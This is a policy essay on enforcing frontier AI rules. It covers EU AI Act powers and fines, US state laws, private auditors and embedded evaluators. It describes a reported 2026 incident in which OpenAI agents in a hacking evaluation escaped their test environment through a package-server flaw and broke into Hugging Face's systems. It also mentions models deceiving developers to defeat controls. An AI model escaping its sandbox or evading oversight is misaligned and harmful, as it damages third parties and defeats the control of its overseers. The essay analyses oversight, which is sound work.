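Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the developer must reply. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, without first showing that the developer's answers fell short.

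Under Article 93 the Commission can "request" that a developer meet its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, so the request works as an order. It can also require a developer to reduce a particular risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. An AI Office with too few people to run evaluations therefore also loses some of its power to give orders. A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding before it closes the case.

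Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover (total sales) in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, hear the reply and conclude that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

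Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after that cut-off, so the extra time does not cover today's most capable models. It could still cause disputes when a developer keeps updating an old model, because someone has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

### The first requests

The AI Office probably sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents AI developers in the EU, and he quotes the title of the letters. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably the date of the announcement. That day was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*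 (2026).

Besides sending safety questions to developers of the most advanced models, the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies may leave a simple request unanswered when it concerns certain AI products, but Article 91 has no such exception for general-purpose models.

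DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that all the companies had replied. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' hacks during the summer. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed.

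The Commission needed to ask because the companies' incident reports had not given it full information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Both companies had briefed officials on their July disclosures before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, so she was presumably referring to other cases. A duty to report incidents cannot help when a company has not noticed the incident, and Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

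In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Even if proceedings open in December, five months will have passed since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a fine or an order would take longer.

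### What a 3% fine deters

The compliance condition, p × q × L > C, shows which breaches such a fine would deter, given the chances of detection (p) and sanction (q). Suppose that a developer had sales of $20 billion last year, so the 3% cap makes its largest possible fine $600 million. Suppose also that it can obey the rules only by delaying a release while it fixes a safeguard, and that each week of delay costs it $50 million in profit. The example further assumes that any fine the Commission imposes is the maximum, and that the developer is risk-neutral and loses nothing else if caught.

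| Delay needed | Cost of delay | p × q must exceed | p must exceed, if q is 80% | p must exceed, if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $50m | 8% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 weeks | $150m | 25% | 31% | 50% |
| 6 weeks | $300m | 50% | 63% | Delay never cheaper |
| 10 weeks | $500m | 83% | Delay never cheaper | Delay never cheaper |

The fine is a reasonable deterrent against skipping a week of checks. To deter a developer from skipping six weeks, the Commission would have to detect nearly two-thirds of breaches and punish four-fifths of those it detected. If it imposed only half the maximum fine, every percentage in the table would double. The cap also lags behind a fast-growing company's sales. If the developer's sales have since tripled to $60 billion, $600 million is only 1% of them.

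Withdrawing the model could cost the developer more than the fine. If a quarter of its sales are in the EU and it loses 40 cents of profit on each dollar of lost sales, a six-month withdrawal would cost it $1 billion. L would rise to $1.6 billion if the Commission also imposed the full fine, and the six-week delay would then be cheaper once p × q passed 19%.

But the Commission may hesitate to order a withdrawal, because European businesses would lose the model too and the American government might retaliate. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. If the Commission imposed the combined penalty in only one detected case in ten, even perfect detection would not make a six-week delay worthwhile for the company. A smaller penalty that the Commission is willing to impose could deter companies more than a severe one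 it rarely uses.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the law

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face raises the question of whether these powers apply to a model before its release. On 9 July OpenAI began an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that an agent used an unknown flaw in a server for downloading software packages to reach the internet from its test environment. OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face's working systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and found that the intrusion had not affected its customers' other models and datasets.

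Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover this, because the models were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during tests. But the official says they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this happened with Hugging Face. Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48.

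The text gives the lawyers considerable support. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* likewise leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Neither passage makes an exception for a model that escapes. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and OpenAI does not supply anything to a business when an agent breaks into that business's server.

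Article 2(8) does keep testing in real-world conditions within the Act, which defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside a simulation, but they reached Hugging Face's real servers. The Commission could argue that the company's intention should not matter once the simulation has failed, although the definition reads more naturally as covering only deliberate trials.

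The Act's duties on systemic risk give the Commission a better argument. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which happens before release. Article 55 also requires them to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, not just from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure of this kind of risk assessment. The Act therefore covers some aspects of development, as Virkkunen says, though a court would have to reconcile that with the testing exemption.

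The outcome may depend on which model took which actions. Article 2(8) covers only tests done before a model reaches the market, so it would not protect a test of a model already on sale in Europe. If the model was new and its developer never sells it there, the exemption probably holds. If the developer does sell it later, the duties that begin with the sale still apply, according to the explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission could then ask how the developer had dealt with the risks that the escape revealed.

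Rules that apply only once a model is sold do not cover models that companies use only internally. Legislators could close this gap by ending the pre-sale exemption whenever a test reaches computers outside the developer's control. They would also need to require an immediate report when this happens.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The table compares their enforcement with the EU's.

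| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | The Commission, through the AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Specialist staff | About 40 in the AI safety unit | No testing agency of its own | The new office; no guaranteed number of specialists |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
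| Order to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

In California, developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. Lawyers can show without much technical help that a company failed to publish a plan, but they would need experts to show that a published plan was misleading.

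A $1 million penalty equals what the developer in the earlier example would lose from about three and a half hours of delay. The developer's real loss might be much larger, because the attorney general can seek a separate penalty for each violation and a lawsuit could damage its reputation. Most of the duties cost little to meet, and a small fine may be enough to make a company publish a document, but it is much less likely to make a company hold back a profitable model.

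SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. A large developer's safety plan must address catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its plan, which gives companies a reason to be cautious about what they promise.

Even so, the Hugging Face intrusion may not have been a reportable incident in California. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that this one did. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so the intrusion might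 meet the first condition, but the second is open to dispute. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computer.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs a court to block these laws or Congress to override them.

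The threat of being overturned can weaken a state law's enforcement even if the law survives. If a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a court or Congress will overturn the law before anybody pays a penalty under it, the developer's expected penalty falls by 40%. The state's lawyers may also have to spend time defending the law when they could be enforcing it.

Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws reasonably argue that a frontier developer sells the same model in every state, and that meeting many different rules would take work that does not make the model safer. A single federal law with good inspectors and a serious penalty would be better than two state laws with small fines. But Congress has not passed one, so an override alone would remove the state rules without replacing them.

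The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, already has some power over AI companies. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Virkkunen said in November that several states were also investigating. The FTC can demand documents, and if a company promised customers a safeguard but did not use it, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive.

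The FTC's power to act against deception could help with dishonest companies, but it is harder to use against a company that has promised nothing and takes a reckless risk. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. The immediate threat is therefore weaker than the size of any later penalty suggests.

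### Why rules weaken when they start to cost money

The EU has already postponed some of its AI rules. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants, were to begin in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties were due to begin. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the regulation moved the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other safety laws already regulate.

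The European Commission said that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems in implementing the Act. Lawfare notes that the proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards, and the bodies that would check systems against them, were ready. This is a serious reason, because a company cannot easily prove that it meets a requirement if nobody has agreed how to test for it. The package was not a general retreat, since it also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged.

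But the episode shows that a rule is most vulnerable as its compliance deadline approaches. Legislators can take credit for passing it long before companies have to pay to comply. As the deadline nears, each company learns how much compliance will cost it and has a strong reason to complain. If the government has also been slow to write standards or hire staff, that becomes another argument for delay.

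Companies that expect a delay have less reason to prepare. Suppose that preparing costs a company $10 million, which it wastes if the government postpones the rule. If the company waits and the rule takes effect on time, it pays an extra $15 million in penalties and rushed work. Let s be the chance of a delay. Waiting is the cheaper choice if

s × $10m > (1 − s) × $15m

which holds when s is above 60%. These figures are invented, but they show how the expectation can feed itself. When many companies wait, the government finds that the industry is unprepared and has another reason to postpone. The companies that prepared on time lose money, and they will be slower to believe the next deadline.

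The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December after legislators agreed to cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators elsewhere could set penalties as a share of turnover, as the EU does, so that the penalties grow with the companies.

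### Making a rule harder to weaken

A deadline written into a statute is harder to move than one that officials control, such as the deadline for earthquake checks that Japan's nuclear regulator let slip before Fukushima. The EU's delay required a public proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which took about eight months. Opponents had time to object, but companies could also stop preparing during that period.

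Deadlines should bind the regulator as well. Articles 91 and 92 require the Commission to give the developer a deadline for providing information or access, but they set no deadline for the Commission to finish its own work. Legislators could require it to open proceedings within, say, three months of a serious incident or publish its reasons for not doing so. They would have to choose the consequence of a missed deadline carefully, because deciding automatically for the company would let dangerous models through when the agency has too few staff, and deciding automatically against it would let the agency block a product by doing nothing.

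A protected budget makes it harder for a government to keep a rule but leave nobody to enforce it. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU charges the largest online platforms a fee to pay for their supervision. A levy of 0.05% on a developer's annual turnover of $20 billion would raise $10 million a year, as much as CAISI's whole budget. The statute would have to reserve the money for enforcement, because a finance ministry could otherwise keep the levy and cut the agency's ordinary funding by the same amount.

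Court review protects companies from arbitrary fines, and it can also protect the regulator. If a minister tells officials to drop a well-supported case, the officials can reply that the company should make its argument in court. But review takes time, and a judgment two years after a model's release may come when hardly anyone still uses it. An order restricting a dangerous model therefore needs to take effect while the case continues, unless a judge suspends it.

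Courts are less useful against a regulator that does too little, because the public has no decision to challenge if the Commission never imposes a fine. Businesses that build products on a developer's model have a right to complain to the AI Office, as Mondaq explains, but a complaint does not oblige the office to punish anyone. In California, nobody can sue for a penalty under SB 53 if the attorney general declines to. A law could require the regulator to answer a well-supported complaint with a written decision, and let the complainant ask a court to review a refusal to act.

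## Private auditors and industry bodies as substitutes for state capacity

The United States has no federal law that obliges a frontier developer to let officials examine its models, and the government's testing centre is small. Passing a new statute and staffing an agency well could take years. Among commentators who accept that the state is weak, some would regulate less, some would hand the work to private bodies, and others would build up the state before imposing heavy rules.

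### Regulate less, delegate or build first

Koonin would regulate less because he thinks governments can regulate how people use AI in areas such as hiring and medicine, but cannot control the development of more capable models. Bank supervisors have leverage because banks need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its models. His best argument is that an unenforceable rule does harm, because it imposes costs on the companies that obey it and gives the public a false sense of safety. He would instead put the effort into defences, such as protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks.

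Even this programme needs a capable state. Koonin wants frontier companies to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body access to them. He warns that such duties can turn into "compliance theater", which is likely if officials cannot interpret the records. Defence also depends on access to information, since a water company can prepare for a new kind of cyberattack only if somebody has told it what the next models can do.

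In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, but if a developer took part and met its certifier's standards, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue it for damages. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose making participation compulsory. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a limit on some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every company covered would have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

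Private regulators could pay market salaries and change their tests within weeks, and competition would give them a reason to find cheaper methods. But they could also compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences. Checking results works for common accidents, which soon reveal a bad regulator, but works poorly for catastrophes, because even a careless company may go decades without one. Ball's version adds a further risk, because a developer approved by a lax certifier would still have one less reason to be careful, and its victims would still lose their claim to compensation.

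In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose putting off strict rules but starting at once on reporting duties, whistleblower protection, legal definitions that officials can update, and the ability to test models. They argue that a state needs a long time to acquire these abilities and will want them whether AI turns out to be dangerous or mostly harmless. Taxpayers lose some money if the danger never comes, but a government without testers could not train them quickly if it did. They also argue against leaving safety to the market. Companies do want to avoid a disaster, but competition pushes them to hurry, and much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

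But an agency with few duties is easy to neglect. The American testing centre lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its safety findings, and because no release legally depended on its work, companies could carry on as before. Winter and Bullock also let politicians decide when the evidence is strong enough for binding rules, and Congress had still not voted on safety tests by September 2026, despite that year's hacks. Their plan would be safer if it set a deadline for Congress to vote.

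### How delegation works

Suppose a legislature wants private auditors to apply the rule against releasing a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon. An agency must first license the auditors. It could give each applicant a model with known faults and count how many the applicant finds. Somebody then has to match auditors with developers and pay the auditors. The law also has to specify what auditors may have access to, such as the model without its safeguards, the full list of the developer's tests, and the staff who ran them.

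The auditor also needs to report to someone other than the developer, which may keep a bad finding to itself. If the auditor reports to the agency, officials can act on the finding, and if it publishes, outsiders can see whether they did. Finally, the agency has to repeat some of the auditors' work and withdraw the licences of those that miss or hide too much.

The payment matters most when the developer chooses the auditor. Let V be the profit that the auditor expects from the developer's future business, and d the increase in the chance of losing that business if the auditor reports a serious fault. Let p be the chance that the agency discovers a fault the auditor kept quiet about, and L the auditor's loss if it then loses its licence. A self-interested auditor reports the fault only if

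p × L > d × V

Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer's future business is worth $20 million to the auditor and that a bad report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. Reporting a fault then costs the auditor an expected $10 million. If losing its licence would cost the auditor $60 million, the agency must catch more than one in six hidden faults to make hiding them more costly than reporting them. If the agency catches only one in 20, the auditor's expected loss from hiding a fault is $3 million.

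If the auditor's parent company also expects $200 million in profit from selling the developer other services, reporting honestly costs $110 million, and even perfect checking would not be enough to deter false reports. But if the agency assigns auditors at random and pays them from a levy on all developers, d falls to nearly zero and a small chance of discovery is enough.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, and each normally chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for a random group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they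 also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the old rules, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was well above it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Measuring chimney smoke again is also easier than repeating a judgement about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

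### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Coin Insider reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party audits of the largest AI models in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, using the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a template. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturers' own employees.

Starting in 2009, Boeing chose which of its employees would check designs against the FAA's rules on the agency's behalf. They stayed on Boeing's payroll and answered to Boeing's managers. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Hardly any passengers had died in accidents on U.S. airlines in the previous decade, so delegation was compatible with a very good safety record.

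The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input, based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had early evidence of the danger. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this test but did not tell the agency. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know about that change either.

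The employees' position helps to explain their silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had fewer than 50 people to supervise about 1,500 of these employees. More in-house experts might not have been enough, because the investigators also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

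In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each person who acts on its behalf and assign them an adviser inside the agency. Managers who interfere with the work of these delegates face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers.

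These changes address most of what went wrong with MCAS, but the employees still work for Boeing. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference harder but could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

An outside AI auditor would depend less on its client than a Boeing employee does on Boeing, but delegating oversight is harder for AI in another way. Aviation regulators delegate safely when a part is familiar and engineers agree on how to test it. Delegation failed with a new piece of software whose danger the FAA had not understood, and nearly everything an auditor of frontier models examines is new in the same way.

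### A FINRA for AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggests an industry body instead of individual auditors. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The new body would have federal oversight, funding mostly from the industry, and a board that includes independent technical experts. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

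Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually have the body write its own tests, which developers could not see in advance. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted it running before the end of the year. The Trump administration was considering a similar body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

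FINRA's power comes from the state. Under federal securities law, a firm that deals in shares with the public generally has to belong to it, so expulsion puts a broker out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules and can rewrite them. A broker can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court, and the SEC can punish FINRA for failing to do its job. In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer that disliked the tests could withhold its next model from testing until release. The compulsory stage would need an act of Congress.

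The case of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows why supervision matters. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many of the most heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police its own members. The association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. Outsiders discovered the problem because share prices are public, but they could not do the same with confidential AI test results.

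In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) works out the institutional details that Hassabis leaves open. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10, and developers would jointly elect the industry members instead of each having a seat. The agency supervising the body would decide which companies count as frontier developers, because existing members could otherwise define the term to suit themselves. If the body missed a deadline for writing a rule, the agency could impose its own. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so it would not depend on fees from the developers it examined.

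Thomas's strongest point is about pay. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. A hundred would cost $100 million, ten times the budget of the government's testing centre. He accepts that Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency pay such salaries from an industry levy. But he says Congress has never given a direct regulator all the advantages of a private body, though it has repeatedly set up private bodies with those advantages.

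In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulating bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas would also keep public oversight, but his plan raises the question of who would supervise the new body. He thinks the SEC knows how to oversee such bodies but lacks people who can judge cyber or biological threats, so he would build the supervisor from the testing staff of the government's centre, then called CAISI. A state that set up the new body because it had too few experts would still have to find experts to supervise it.

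A frontier AI body would also have only a handful of members, each important to the economy, whereas FINRA regulates more than 3,000 firms, few of which could hurt it by objecting. Thomas expects rivals to want each other scrutinised, since any given rule burdens some of them more than others. But they might also be lenient with each other, expecting the same in return, as the Nasdaq dealers were over prices.

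### Audits by law and by promise

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of large frontier developers, which goes beyond the safety plans and incident reports that California and New York require. A developer under such a law cannot end the audits after a bad finding, but if it is allowed to replace the auditor, the auditor still has a reason to be lenient.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, was close to Ball's plan. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct to the state. A register lets officials remove a dishonest auditor, but enrolling does not prove that an auditor is competent.

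At the federal level, companies' commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The government does not appoint the auditor or set a common testing method.

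Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators (quoted in full in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Evaluators with this kind of access, known as embedded evaluators, work inside the company and can watch training as it happens. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

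The evaluators then had to negotiate their terms. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The table shows the terms some evaluators obtained, alongside those of the Accord.

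| Arrangement | What the evaluator may see | Where its findings go |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Public, without Anthropic's approval; Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Public only if Anthropic approves |
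| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Material on agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence |
| White House Accord | Left to each company | A committee of the company's board |

METR has the best terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have Anthropic hardware and office space, and that METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI is not allowed to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms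 the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these pilots but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That seems right, since an employee's access is not limited to a list of agreed claims. He also notes that OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of the work by Goodfire, another of the company's four assessors, which makes it look more like contract work than an audit.

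Money complicates Anthropic's arrangements too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations by the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. In the inequality, V includes that whole business. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer with which they have other significant commercial dealings. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. They would not depend on Anthropic for fees, but they would still have reason to fear losing access.

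Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. His more serious objection is that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. The company relaxed its terms within days in October and could tighten them as quickly.

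In October Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large AI developer. Evaluators would have to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That condition would bar developers from paying more for a favorable review, but an evaluator may still worry that an unfavorable one will lose it the next contract.

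The bill would give the government little power to act on most bad findings. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only over a predictable and imminent danger that threatened to cost over $1 billion or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An evaluator who found a dangerous fault below that level could publish it, but the department could not have the model stopped. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House.

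### What the state must still do itself

Private evaluators can do most of the testing, and in 2026 they did more of it inside American companies than the government could. But they cannot give themselves a right of entry, so the legislature has to decide which developers must admit them and what they may see, and make refusal an offence. The state should also assign the evaluators and collect the money to pay them. This takes few experts, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that it has considerable benefits.

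Checking the evaluators takes more skill. Suppose there are 15 audits a year, three for each of five developers. If an agency repeated three of them, chosen at random, and found every hidden fault in those three, it would catch 20% of all hidden faults. That is just above the one in six at which, on the figures used earlier, honesty is more profitable than hiding faults. METR took 11 weeks to investigate Anthropic, and at that pace three audits would occupy one expert team for 33 weeks. In practice the team would miss some faults, so the agency would need a second team. It would also need people with security clearance for any test that draws on secret knowledge of weapons.

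Officials have to keep the decision to stop a release, because it can cost a company billions and a court may have to enforce it. They also have to keep the power to punish. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI has not yet answered the claim at trial, but it cannot end the lawsuit by withdrawing access, as it could end an evaluator's work.

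## Using chips, contracts and subsidies to enforce AI safety

A government without an AI safety law still controls things that developers want, such as export licences, public contracts, subsidies and permits to build data centres. It can withhold them from a company that skips a safety test, much as South Korea denied credit to companies that missed their export targets. In June 2026 the United States used its export powers more forcefully and made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models for 18 days.

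### What the state can withhold

| | What the state grants | What it can ask for | How officials can check | Does a rich developer still need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences, time on public supercomputers | Secure data centres, records of who uses the chips | Sales records, site visits | Only for projects abroad; it needs no licence to buy chips at home |
| Public contracts | Sales to government agencies | Model evaluations, incident reports | Tests before and during the contract | Hardly for the money, more for its reputation |
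| Subsidies and tax credits | Grants, cheap loans, lower taxes | Actions that auditors can count | Audits before each payment | Rarely; chip makers need them more |
| Power and land permits | A grid connection, a site, the right to build | Security, access for inspectors, tests of models trained there | Inspections, electricity meters | Yes, but it can look for another site |

A tool's strength depends on what the company would lose, minus what it could get elsewhere. By this measure, public contracts are weak. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a developer keeps 40% of the contract's value as profit, losing it would cost the developer at most $80 million. In the earlier example, each week of delay cost a developer $50 million, so it would give up the contract rather than lose $100 million by holding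 back a model for two weeks.

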